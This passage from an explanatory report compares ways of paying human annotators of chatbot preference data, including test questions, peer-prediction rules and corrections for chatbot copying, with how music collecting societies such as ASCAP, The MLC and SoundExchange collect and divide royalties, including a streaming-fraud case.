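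Conflicting instructions also weaken the comparison. In the version of the task that the researchers reproduce, the social media question includes an instruction to select the answer that recommends negative comments, but the general instructions were to choose the safer answer. Some people who failed this check may have read closely and decided not to endorse the nastier reply.

The experiment's main limitation as evidence about pay is that every annotator was offered the bonus. It compares two ways to decide who gets the bonus, so it can't show whether the money made anyone more careful. Testing that would require a group with the same questions and no bonus. Liu and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Harris found that rewards based on test questions made workers more accurate, but that study used human resources tasks. The seven ordinary pairs were also ones on which a reward model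 was at least 90% confident, so the results are weak evidence about the contested comparisons that make up much of real preference data.

### Easy questions, shared answers and chatbots

Annotators have good reason to look for the test questions. Liu and colleagues cite work by Checco and colleagues on how workers can collude to defeat the system. OpenAI's contractors already swap advice in Slack channels, where they could easily share a list of known test questions. A company can replace its questions often and give different ones to different people, but both measures require more questions.

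Liu and colleagues reply that test questions taken from the same data as the ordinary tasks should be hard to recognise. But they also require test questions to have certain answers, and the more certain an answer is, the less its pair resembles the close calls around it. An annotator who learns that the obvious pairs decide the bonus can answer those correctly at a glance and click through the rest.

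Even annotators who don't try to spot test questions may behave differently on easy ones. Seeing that an answer encourages harassment takes a few seconds, while finding a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer takes several minutes. An annotator can pass every test question of the first kind without ever checking a fact. The coin-flip model excludes this possibility by assuming that annotators take the same care with every pair, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on annotators treating test questions and ordinary ones the same way. To reward fact-checking, a company would need test questions whose answers are certain but not obvious, such as a pair in which the more polished answer contains an error that an expert has confirmed.

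Chatbots make it even harder to choose test questions. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) studies annotators who can copy an AI assistant's output instead of checking it. Suppose checking a question takes effort worth 5 pence. If the assistant is wrong on one question in ten, checking changes the result only one time in ten, so the reward for a right answer has to be at least 50 pence to make checking worthwhile. If the assistant is wrong on one question in 100, the reward has to be at least £5. The paper proves that, under any rule that pays only for accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the assistant improves. The proof covers test questions and bonuses for agreement with other people. More elaborate rules can slow the increase but can't prevent it.

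Yin and colleagues propose planting tasks on which the assistant is wrong, and paying a bonus only for correcting those. If one task in ten contains a planted error and the bonus is 50 pence, an annotator who checks carefully can expect to earn an average bonus of 5 pence per task, however good the assistant normally is. The company can insert errors itself or reuse the assistant's past mistakes. Yin and colleagues argue that annotators would find these hard to spot, particularly the genuine past mistakes, because recognising one generally means checking the answer, which is what the company wants.

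They tested the idea only in simulations, with an assumed formula for how annotators respond to money. It also works best when the company controls the assistant. Contractors who break the rules use whatever chatbot they like, so the company would have to collect comparisons that popular chatbots get wrong. Picking the pairs on which a reward model is most confident instead favours questions that AI finds easy, and an annotator who pasted all of them into a good chatbot would probably earn the full bonus.

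### Honest disagreement

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), by two of the researchers behind the follow-up, proposes a measure that needs no separate test questions. It considers ordinary ChatGPT users who sometimes see two replies and choose one. A company can't plant questions among prompts that users write themselves, and can't expect users to judge the same pair twice. The paper instead proposes taking one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If fully attentive people choose the stronger model's reply 70% of the time, and random clickers choose it 50% of the time, a user who chooses it 60% of the time is about half attentive.

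Cai and Li use this estimate to filter the labels, but a company could also base contractors' bonuses on it, and contractors would have no special questions to spot. But the estimate is rough. After 100 comparisons, the half-attentive user's score would typically be off by about 0.25 in either direction. The method also counts an honest preference for the weaker model's style as inattention.

Test questions can penalise honest disagreement in the same way. A reward model's confidence in an answer shows that most people would choose it, but some who choose the other may have read carefully. Someone who sincerely disagrees with three of ten official answers will fail if the pass mark is eight, however closely they read.

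OpenAI also used agreement to select annotators for InstructGPT, an early use of RLHF. According to Coyne, the project applied a "soft" rejection to annotators who agreed with its designers less than 75% of the time. On data like Anthropic's, where the reported agreement was 63%, that cutoff would exclude most careful people. Coyne sees InstructGPT's annotators as stand-ins for the designers, who openly said they were training the model on their own preferences. The same rule would be a mistake in a project meant to find out what the public thinks.

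Self-consistency monitoring avoids the problem because it compares each annotator's answers only with their own earlier ones. A company could also limit its test questions to matters of fact, such as which of two answers gets a date wrong. Annotators could then disagree about tone or politics without losing money, but the bonus would give them no direct reason to think hard about either.

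## Paying annotators for agreement with other people's answers

In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen compared fourteen social and financial incentive schemes on a content analysis task, in which online workers answered set questions about some material. Workers in the control group got about 2.08 answers right on average. The two schemes that did best both made workers think about their peers' answers, one by asking workers to predict them and the other by threatening a penalty for disagreeing with them. With this many schemes, one or two could look good by chance, but Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment rules, describes the benefit of the prediction scheme as highly significant.

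Paying annotators based on other people's answers is attractive for preference labels because, unlike using test questions, it doesn't require the company to know any answers in advance. Economists call such payment rules peer prediction.

### The trouble with matching answers

The simplest rule pays two people whenever they give the same answer. Von Ahn and Dabbish used it in a 2004 game where two strangers labelled the same picture and scored if their words matched. Lehmann points out that players do best by guessing what most people would say. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

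Annotators can match each other's preference labels without reading anything by always choosing the first answer. Suppose two careful annotators each independently pick the better answer 80% of the time. They are both right on 64% of comparisons and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. At 10 pence per match, each earns an average of 6.8 pence per comparison, while two annotators who always choose the first answer each earn 10 pence.

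If the better answer comes first half the time, a careful annotator whose colleagues all choose the first answer matches them half the time and earns an average of 5 pence. So does an annotator who always chooses the first answer while colleagues work carefully. Each person therefore does best by copying the others. Everyone working carefully and everyone choosing the first answer are both Nash equilibria, meaning that nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

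### Subtracting the agreement that takes no effort

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, correct for this by looking at answers to different tasks. If two people agree only because they always choose the first answer, they will "agree" just as often when one is judging a reply about public speaking and the other a reply about tax. In its simplest form, the rule is

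$$\text{score} = \text{agreement on the same task} - \text{agreement across different tasks}$$

The table gives average scores when the better answer comes first half the time, and so does the longer one:

| What both annotators do | Agreement on the same task | Agreement across different tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully, each right 80% of the time | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always choose the first answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
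| Click at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always choose the longer answer | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work by everyone is a Nash equilibrium under this rule, and that no other equilibrium pays more. But they assume that an annotator who makes no effort can only guess. Annotators can also judge answers by length, which they can see at a glance. The last row of the table shows that two people who both do this score almost three times as much as two careful ones. They don't need to talk to each other, since length is an obvious thing to go by. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) acknowledges more generally that coordinating on an unintended signal may pay better than telling the truth.

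The proof also assumes that every task has a correct answer and that annotators don't know whose answers the company will compare with theirs. Careful annotators score less when the better answer usually appears in the same position. If the first answer were better 90% of the time, they would score only 0.06. A company can prevent this by shuffling the order of the answers.

The rule can be expensive. If judging a pair carefully takes effort worth 5 pence, a point has to be worth about 28 pence, because careful work earns only 0.18 of a point on average. The score for a single comparison can also be negative, so Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding one point to every payment. Careful annotators would then earn an average of 33 pence per comparison, and people who always chose the first answer without judging would earn 28 pence. A company that already pays a wage could count part of it towards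 the extra point and pay a bonus based on the total score. Over 100 comparisons, a careful annotator would average 18 points and someone clicking at random would average zero, though either total would typically vary by about seven points through chance.

### Asking for a prediction too

The scheme that asked Shaw, Horton and Chen's workers to predict their peers' answers came from the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives an answer and also estimates how everyone else will answer. The rule then rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted:

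$$\text{score for an answer} = \ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who gave it}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the warm reply to the nervous speaker and 30% prefer the blunt one, but annotators predicted, on average, that the split would be 80% to 20%. Those who chose the blunt reply score ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, and those who chose the warm one score ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. A separate score rewards accurate predictions.

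The rule relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about everyone else's. Someone who likes the blunt reply will usually estimate its support to be higher than other people do. That person should therefore think that the others are underestimating its support and that an honest answer will score well. Unlike simple agreement pay, the rule can reward an unpopular view.

This payment method only works if people start from similar beliefs and the group is large. *Eliciting health beliefs* adds that predicting other people's answers takes extra mental effort and makes the payment harder to understand. According to Lehmann, checking a prediction that one person in 16 will give a particular answer takes at least 16 responses. Few companies would want to buy 16 labels for every pair of chatbot replies.

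Most experiments on the truth serum don't really test the formula. Prelec suggested not explaining it to participants, and instead assuring them that honest answers would earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and puts Shaw, Horton and Chen's scheme in the same category. The assurance seems to improve honesty, as *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments* (Frank, Cebrian and colleagues, 2017) found. According to Lehmann, the researchers paid people extra for reporting heads in coin flips and high numbers on dice, and told some of them that an algorithm would rate their truthfulness. Those who were told this exaggerated less. Showing them their scores during the experiment added little.

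Lehmann also describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec on hypothetical donations. People who actually had to pay gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they had been assured that honest answers would earn them the most.

The assurance may be untrue, since honesty pays best only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold. Contractors who talk to each other might soon work this out. The best evidence for the formula itself is a different experiment by Weaver and Prelec, in which people received no assurance and were simply shown their scores after each question. As the survey went on, they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names.

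### What people do when they understand the rule

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) explained an older peer prediction rule to players on Mechanical Turk and had them repeatedly play a game based on it. In each round, every player secretly received one of two kinds of sweet, M&M's or gummy bears, and told a clown which it was. The clown couldn't check, and based each payment on the players' claims. In one three-player version, players earned an average of $0.91 a round if everyone was honest and $1.50 if everyone claimed M&M's.

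By the end, the players in about 46% of these games all said they had received M&M's, whether or not they had. Players settled on honesty in at most 5% of the games. Another group played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them were honest throughout.

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule would pay nothing for this kind of uniform answer, but that may not be enough to make people honest. Gao and colleagues also tried a version in which identical claims earned only $0.15 and honesty about $0.50. Players settled on identical claims in hardly any games, but they didn't settle on honesty in any. Many seem to have been looking for a profitable strategy under a rule they found hard to follow.

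The game made collusion easy, because players saw a summary of the others' claims after every round. Being honest also took them no effort, whereas an annotator on flat pay has to read two long replies to give an honest opinion. The two-thirds figure therefore probably makes flat pay look better than it would be for annotation.

In a more encouraging experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Lehmann describes, 1,284 people on Prolific made ten forecasts each. Some earned more for matching the predictions of "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts. This group was more accurate than people on flat pay, and about as accurate as people paid according to the actual outcomes. Matching a trusted group is safer than matching one another, because people gain nothing by agreeing on a lazy answer that the experts won't give. A company could use a panel of expert annotators in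 the same way, but would have to pay for the panel.

### Three replies instead of two

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats tasks as interchangeable, but comparisons aren't, because they depend on one another. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this pattern to build a payment rule for RLHF and other uses. The rule needs three replies to the same prompt and three annotators, each judging a different pair.

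Suppose Ana compares a warm reply with a blunt one and prefers the warm one. If her choice reflects something other people see too, a third reply should do better against the blunt reply than against the warm one. Ben compares the third reply with the blunt one, and Carla compares it with the warm one. Ana gains a point if Ben prefers the third reply and loses one if he prefers the blunt one. She also gains a point if Carla prefers the warm reply and loses one if Carla prefers the third. If people prefer the third reply to the blunt one 70% of the time and to the warm one 40% of the time, Ana can expect 0.4 points from Ben's answer and 0.2 from Carla's, or 0.6 in total. If she had chosen the blunt reply, she could have expected to lose 0.6 points.

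If everyone always chooses the first reply or clicks at random, the average payment is zero. Chen and colleagues prove that answering honestly is an equilibrium, and that annotators can't earn more in any other equilibrium where they all follow the same strategy. They assume that annotators care only about the money and have broadly similar tastes.

They applied this rule to existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi, without paying anyone. The rankings came from 249 Japanese women aged 30 to 49. Most had grown up in the same part of the country, and all had taken more than five minutes. Over 75% of the women would have earned a positive average payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. So even in a group selected for similar tastes, up to a quarter of people who presumably answered honestly would have earned nothing or lost money on average.

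Developers can apply peer prediction to AI systems as well as people. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) proposes using peer prediction scores to evaluate language models and, in training, to reward them for honest and informative answers. The paper proves that a large and diverse enough pool of participants can make up for differences in their starting beliefs. A model trained on these scores will respond to them, but a contractor may not understand or believe the payment rule.

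### Two annotators with the same chatbot

Contractors who paste comparisons into the same chatbot will agree with each other without communicating. If the chatbot gives two of them the same verdict on 95% of shared tasks, their answers to different tasks will match about half the time. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule gives them a score of 0.45, compared with 0.18 for two careful people, so the bonus would reward the behaviour that Mercor dismisses people for.

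In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose a correction that pays annotators only for agreement that a chatbot's answers don't predict. The company asks a chatbot to judge the same pairs, then groups them by its verdict. It still rewards two annotators for agreeing on the same pair, but subtracts their agreement across different pairs in the same group. In the group where the chatbot chose the first reply, two annotators who copied it will both have chosen the first reply every time, so they agree as much across different pairs as on the same pair and score zero.

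Zhang and colleagues tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot replies, each judged by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, clicked at random or usually gave the most common label. The new score ranked a real annotator above a cheat 85% of the time, compared with 70% for a later version of Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and 65% for simple agreement. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, both older scores ranked cheats above real annotators more often than not.

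The method has to use roughly the same chatbot as the cheats do, and it catches only simple cheating. Someone who forms an opinion and then blends it with the chatbot's verdict may escape. The chatbots in the test, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also old, which matters because a better chatbot leaves less for careful people to add. If annotators are right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently of the chatbot, their average score under the corrected rule falls like this:

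| Share of pairs the chatbot gets right | Score for careful annotators |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.18 |
| 80% | 0.12 |
| 95% | 0.03 |
| 99% | 0.01 |

Copying a chatbot's answers still earns a little in practice, because a chatbot can give different verdicts when asked again, and Zhang and colleagues found that two copies of its answers still had something in common after the correction. With a strong enough chatbot, that small remainder could earn more than careful work. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* found a similar problem with bonuses for accuracy. The correction is therefore most useful for judgements on which people agree with each other but not with chatbots.

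### Unpopular opinions and attempts to steer the model

The penalty for honest disagreement can be large. Suppose 70% of annotators like warm replies, 30% like blunt ones, and everyone reports their taste honestly. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, someone in the minority matches a random colleague 30% of the time on the same task and 50% of the time across different tasks, for an average score of −0.20. By pretending to like warm replies, that person would average +0.20. If everyone in the minority does this, the company's data will show unanimous support for warm replies.

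Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can fail in the same way when opinions are polarised. For example, when people rank the features of a phone, an early adopter who is paid according to the choices of two cautious buyers may earn more by lying. They also propose a rule for social networks that rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with a stranger. This could protect a minority whose members know each other, but friends are also best able to collude.

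All these rules assume that annotators want money and don't care what the company does with their answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who do care. In one of its examples, two annotators have different priorities, say warmth and accuracy. The company can build chatbot A, which offers half a point of each, or chatbot B, which offers three-quarters of a point of warmth and no accuracy. If both annotators are honest, A is worth 1 point in total and B is worth 0.75, so the company builds A. But if the one who likes warmth pretends to dislike accuracy, the two opinions on accuracy cancel out, A appears to be worth only 0.5, and the company builds B.

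Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case, a single annotator of this kind can ruin the result of an existing training method. But with *k* annotators, any method that removes every incentive to lie may deliver as little as 1/*k* of the possible benefit, or 1% with 100 annotators. This follows from a theorem about voting, which implies that such a method must either let one fixed person decide or always choose between the same two options.

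They get around this by adding assumptions, chiefly that the company can adjust each quality of the chatbot separately. Their method estimates how much each annotator values each quality and takes the median. If five people's weights on accuracy are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 7, the median is 5, and it stays at 5 if the last person claims 100. The average would jump from 4.8 to 23.4. The company needs enough varied labels from every annotator to estimate their weights, and annotators still have a small incentive to lie.

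*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) instead proposes changing how much each annotator's feedback counts during training, so that the most accurate annotators gain influence. The accumulated loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds roughly double it, whereas under simple averaging it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Hao and Duan tested their method in simulations, and Kleine Buening and colleagues' results are purely theoretical, so neither paper shows how real annotators would respond.

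Agreement scores might help a company notice someone like the contractor who told Cox about deliberately picking the worst answer, because a person who reverses careful judgements scores −0.18 compared with careful colleagues. But the honest annotator who prefers blunt replies scores −0.20, so a company that dismissed people for low scores would dismiss the honest annotator too.

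## How music's collective licensing collects and divides money

Test questions and peer prediction both require a company to measure the quality of each contributor's work. Music's collecting societies mostly pay by use, so they don't have to judge how good a song is. They charge businesses that play music, count or estimate what those businesses play, and divide the money among the people who hold rights to that music.

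Collective licensing reduces the number of contracts needed. Suppose 1,000 bars want to play songs by 1,000 songwriters. If every bar made a deal with every songwriter, they would need a million contracts. If the songwriters all join one society and each bar takes a blanket licence (a single licence for everything the society represents), they need only 2,000. *Pro-Copyright, Pro-AI* (Huss-Ekerhult and Baris, 2025), an article in favour of collective licences for AI training, similarly argues that new technologies keep making it harder for individuals to track the use of their work and negotiate with the users.

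Songwriters and publishers founded the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), the oldest American society for licensing public performances, in 1914. It licenses over 20 million works to hundreds of thousands of users. In its *Comments of the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers* (2025), submitted to the US Copyright Office, ASCAP argues that even the largest publishers couldn't negotiate with every nightclub, restaurant and broadcaster that plays their songs.

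### The song and the recording

Recorded music involves two copyrights. One covers the song's words and music and usually belongs to the songwriters and their publishers. The other covers a particular recording of the song and usually belongs to a record company. Dolly Parton wrote "I Will Always Love You" and Whitney Houston made the best-known recording, so when a webcaster plays Houston's version, Parton's side earns money from the song and Houston's side from the recording.

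In the United States, different organisations collect for the two copyrights, and some uses pay only one side:

| Use | Songwriters and publishers | Performers and record companies |
|---|---|---|
| AM/FM radio, bars and concerts | Performance royalties through ASCAP, its rival BMI or a smaller society | No royalty under US copyright law |
| Webcasts and satellite radio, where listeners can't choose the song | Performance royalties through the same societies | Royalties through SoundExchange |
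| On-demand streaming, such as Spotify | Performance royalties through the same societies, plus mechanical royalties, mostly through the Mechanical Licensing Collective (The MLC) | Whatever their contracts provide |

A mechanical royalty pays for copying a song, and US law treats an on-demand stream as both a copy and a performance. The MLC's *What is SoundExchange?* warns musicians not to confuse the two organisations' royalties. A singer who writes her own songs may need all three kinds of organisation to collect everything she is owed.

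Musicians join ASCAP voluntarily, and joining gives it the right to license their songs. SoundExchange works differently because the law gives webcasters a licence to play recordings, at rates that government-appointed judges set. Performers can't refuse, but according to SoundExchange's *General FAQ Archive* they have to register to receive the money. They can still negotiate a separate licence with a webcaster.

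### From a licence fee to a royalty

The price of a blanket licence usually depends on the size of the business rather than the number of songs it plays. *Economic Analysis of Music Copyright* explains that broadcasters often pay a percentage of their advertising revenue. TVMLC's *Calculating Your Station's Fees* describes how television stations split an industry-wide fee according to the size of each local market and each station's ratings. Once a station has paid, playing another song costs it nothing extra. A song's royalty is therefore a share of a pool of money, and its size depends on how often that song and all the others are played.

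ASCAP has long divided its pools by a principle it calls "follow the dollar", so money from television stations goes to songs on television. According to an older HowStuffWorks guide, ASCAP gave each song credits by multiplying weights for things such as the type of use, the licensee and the time of day, and added bonus credits for the biggest radio hits. Suppose a radio play has a weight of 5 for the station and 1 for everything else, and an allowance for money from bars and restaurants raises the total by 10%. The play earns 5.5 credits. If a credit is worth $4, the song earns $22, which the songwriter and publisher share.

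That allowance exists because ASCAP usually doesn't know what bars play. According to HowStuffWorks, ASCAP assumed that bars played roughly the same songs as local radio and television. This assumption costs little to apply and probably works well for a bar with the radio on, but when local bands play their own songs, the bar's fee goes largely to people whose music nobody there heard. ASCAP objects that most live venues take no responsibility for reporting what musicians perform, so the societies and their members must pay for the tracking.

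In 2025 ASCAP collected $1.945 billion and made $1.759 billion available to its members, as Cantrell reports in *ASCAP Posts Record-Breaking $1.945 Billion In Revenue* (2026). The other 10% or so covers its costs. Members elect a board of 12 writers and 12 publishers, which gives songwriters an equal say with publishers in the rules for dividing the money. ASCAP is a non-profit. BMI used to be one too, but private equity investors now own it. In many other countries, societies also set aside some money for cultural and social purposes instead of dividing it all by use.

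### Money without an owner

Each month, streaming services tell The MLC which recordings people played and how much the services owe. The MLC then tries to match each recording to a registered song and pays whoever has claimed a share of that song. It processed $86.8 million on July 14, 2026, mostly for plays in April, according to its *July 2026 Member Newsletter* (2026). It matched almost 83% of this money to songs and sent $63.6 million to its members. It also paid $9.2 million from earlier months after new registrations let it identify more songs.

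A match isn't always enough. If two people wrote a song and only one has claimed her half, The MLC pays her and holds the other half. By February 2026 it was holding $614.9 million from five years of streaming, which The MLC's *2025 Annual Royalty Recap* breaks down by cause:

| Why The MLC still holds the money | Amount | Share of all royalties processed |
|---|---|---|
| No match between the recording and a registered song | $328.2 million | 7.8% |
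| A match, but nobody has claimed part of the song | $260.5 million | 6.2% |
| Ownership disputes, legal holds and similar problems | $26.2 million | 0.6% |

Much of this money will eventually reach its owners. When The MLC started work in 2021, streaming services gave it $397 million in older royalties they hadn't been able to match. The MLC's *December 2025 Member Updates* (2025) reports that it has since matched and paid out nearly $229 million of that, or 58%. Members can search the data on unmatched recordings and propose matches.

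The MLC can't hold unmatched royalties forever, so in 2027 it will start dividing what remains from 2021 by market share. A publisher whose songs account for 20% of the relevant market will receive 20% of the leftover money, even if it owns none of the unmatched songs. Large publishers have staff to register their songs, so much of the leftover money was probably earned by independent writers who didn't know they had to register. Market share is a practical way to close the accounts, but it gives publishers with well-documented songs money earned by people whose registrations were missing or incomplete.

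Even with good records, the calculation can go wrong. In 2026 The MLC discovered that its system had wrongly divided some back payments from Spotify and Apple among each company's services. The totals were right, but some members received too much and others too little. The MLC corrected the Apple payments in June and was still correcting Spotify's in July.

### Two ways to divide a subscription

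Suppose a streaming service has two subscribers, who each pay $10 a month. One plays artist A 90 times, and the other plays artist B 10 times. To keep the sums simple, the service passes on all the money.

Most large services use pro rata division, which puts all the money in one pool:

$$\text{artist's payment} = \text{total pool} \times \frac{\text{plays of the artist}}{\text{plays of everyone}}$$

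The pool is $20 and there are 100 plays, so each play earns 20 cents. Division by subscriber instead splits each person's fee among the artists that person played:

| Artist | Plays | Pro rata | By subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | $18 | $10 |
| B | 10 | $2 | $10 |

Under pro rata division, $8 from artist B's only listener goes to artist A, whom that listener never played. Supporters of division by subscriber object to this, but their method pays artist B $1 per play and artist A only 11 cents. People who think artists should earn the same for every play will prefer pro rata, while those who think each listener's fee should go to the artists they chose will prefer division by subscriber.

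The two methods give identical results if all subscribers pay the same fee and play the same number of songs. Changing the method therefore moves money from artists whose fans listen a lot to artists whose fans listen less. This doesn't necessarily help unknown musicians, since a star whose fans listen for an hour a week would gain, and an obscure band whose few fans play it all day would lose.

Neither method determines how large the pool should be. In 2024 Spotify began treating its main paid plans as bundles of music and audiobooks, which reduced what it owed for songs. Billboard estimated that this would cost songwriters and publishers $150 million in American mechanical royalties in the first year, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*.

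Some critics want a minimum payment per stream instead. ABC News describes a bill by two members of Congress, Rashida Tlaib and Jamaal Bowman, that would give artists at least one cent per stream, funded by an extra subscription fee and a 10% levy on the platforms' other revenue. Before the service and the record company take their shares, a subscriber who pays $10 a month generates one cent per play if they play 1,000 songs that month, and a third of a cent if they play 3,000. The minimum would therefore need a good deal of new money and would also raise the reward for faking plays.

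### Fake plays and how services fight them

Pro rata division gives cheats a way to take money from other people's subscriptions. Suppose a fraudster, C, joins the two-subscriber service, pays $10 and has software play C's own songs 900 times. The pool rises to $30, but there are now 1,000 plays, each worth three cents:

| Artist | Pro rata, before the fraud | Pro rata, after | By subscriber, after |
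|---|---|---|---|
| A | $18 | $2.70 | $10 |
| B | $2 | $0.30 | $10 |
| C | None | $27 | $10 |

C makes a $17 profit, all at the expense of A and B. Under division by subscriber, C would get back only the $10, and in practice less, because the service keeps a share. This is a strong argument for division by subscriber, although a fraudster who took over other people's accounts could still redirect their fees.

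Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, used AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and had bots, automated accounts that pose as listeners, play them billions of times. Compton reports in *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (2026) that he used up to 10,000 bot accounts at a time. In one month of 2023 they produced 80.9 million plays, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). If 10,000 accounts shared those plays equally, each played about 270 songs a day. At three minutes a song, that is over 13 hours of music a day, which is a lot but could pass for a shop playing music during opening hours.

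Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud on March 19, 2026 and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*, 2026). On October 6 a judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Cooke, in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (2026), calls Smith the first streaming fraudster convicted in the United States, though Denmark had already convicted one.

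Smith's lawyers argued that the scheme had no real impact on artists or songwriters. Prosecutors disagreed, and pro rata division supports their position, since every dollar he received came out of a shared pool. But the loss to any one musician was tiny. Smith collected about $1.2 million a year between 2017 and 2024, while The MLC alone, which handles only one kind of royalty, processed $943 million in 2025. Musicians are unlikely to notice such a small loss in their own payments, so somebody else has to look for it.

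A distributor flagged Smith's plays as abuse in March 2018 and threatened in October to remove his music, according to Novaknown's *Flagged as Abuse in 2018, Michael Smith's AI-song Bots Kept Getting Paid* (2026), which cites court papers. Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and continued for about six more years. The music distributor iMusician, in *How to Become a Music Producer*, credits The MLC with an important part in uncovering the fraud.

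Streaming services and distributors now use technical checks to find suspicious patterns and "know your customer" rules to identify who is uploading music. The industry has also taken legal action against companies that sell fake plays. In 2024 Spotify also stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months.

A minimum play count makes it less profitable to avoid attention by spreading fake plays over a huge number of songs. But Smith's 80.9 million plays in one month would have been enough to give 80,900 songs 1,000 plays each. The minimum also takes royalties from honest musicians with few listeners. Each loses only a few dollars a year, and the money goes to artists with more plays. Identity checks seem better aimed at someone like Smith, because he has to receive the money somewhere.

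### Session musicians

The musician whose name is on a recording is the featured artist. The recording may also include session musicians and singers, whom a record company or artist hires to perform a part. They typically receive a fee for the session. They may also earn money when people play the recording, depending on their contract and the kind of service that plays it.

For webcasts and satellite radio, US law reserves a share for them. Section 114 of the copyright statute, which the government publishes on govinfo, divides the royalties that SoundExchange collects as follows, after its costs:

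| Recipient | Share | Out of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of the recording, usually a record company | 50% | $500 |
| Featured artists | 45% | $450 |
| Session musicians, through a fund | 2.5% | $25 |
| Session singers, through a fund | 2.5% | $25 |

SoundExchange's *Digital performance royalties* gives the same percentages, with the two funds' shares combined into 5%. SoundExchange pays the featured artists directly, so a record company can't keep their 45% to recover an old debt.

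Session players have no such guarantee when someone chooses the same recording on Spotify, because the statute leaves payment for on-demand streaming to their contracts. A guitarist who accepted a single fee with no further claim earns nothing from on-demand plays, but she is still entitled to money from the fund if webcasters play the track.

The law also treats session performers more as a group than it does featured artists. It requires SoundExchange to pay featured artists for each recording, but requires only that an independent administrator distribute the other 5% to session performers. Record companies and performers' unions jointly appoint the administrator. The administrator has to find out who played a guitar part, which may be hard if nobody kept a list, but doesn't have to work out how much the part contributed to the song's popularity.

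The AFM & SAG-AFTRA Intellectual Property Rights Distribution Fund does this work, and pays people whether or not they belong to a union. In 2023 it distributed a record sum of more than $91 million, including royalties from abroad, according to MusicRow's *AFM & SAG-AFTRA Fund Distributes Record $91 Million In Royalties*. In an earlier year, about 50,000 people shared more than $70 million. The average payment was about $1,500, a useful supplement for most session players but an amount few could live on. AFM Local 655, a branch of the American Federation of Musicians, calls the fund "probably the best kept secret in the AFM" in its *Membership Benefits* (2025), so some players presumably never claim their money.

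A small percentage can still produce a large fund when the law applies it to a whole industry. SoundExchange distributed $991.5 million in 2025 (SoundExchange, 2026), and 5% of that is about $50 million. The total was 5.9% lower than in 2024, partly because the satellite broadcaster SiriusXM reported lower revenue. SoundExchange has also been suing SiriusXM since 2023 for alleged underpayment. Session musicians' royalties depend on SiriusXM's sales and accounts, which the musicians don't control.

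Session players have some influence over SoundExchange through their union, which has a seat on its board, according to SoundExchange's *Statement of significant interest*. They also get a share of the royalties that an older, smaller scheme collects on digital recording equipment. The statute on govinfo assigns two-thirds of that money to a fund for sound recordings and reserves 4% of the fund for session musicians and singers.

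Congress reserved a fixed share of webcasting royalties for session players but none for producers, mixers and sound engineers, although they may shape a recording more than a session guitarist does. They get part of the royalties if the featured artist tells SoundExchange to pay them. For recordings made before November 1995, a producer who has a contractual right to royalties and has tried for at least four months to get an answer from the artist can apply for 2% of the recording's receipts, which comes out of the artist's share. The artist can block this by objecting.

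### Antitrust supervision of ASCAP and BMI

A society that licenses millions of songs at one price saves a lot of negotiation, but it stops those songs from competing on price. A radio station can hardly do without ASCAP's songs, so ASCAP could charge a great deal if nothing restrained it. Since 1941, ASCAP and BMI have operated under consent decrees, which are court-enforced settlements with the US Department of Justice. In 1979, in a case between BMI and the broadcaster CBS, the Supreme Court ruled that blanket licences are not automatically illegal price-fixing.

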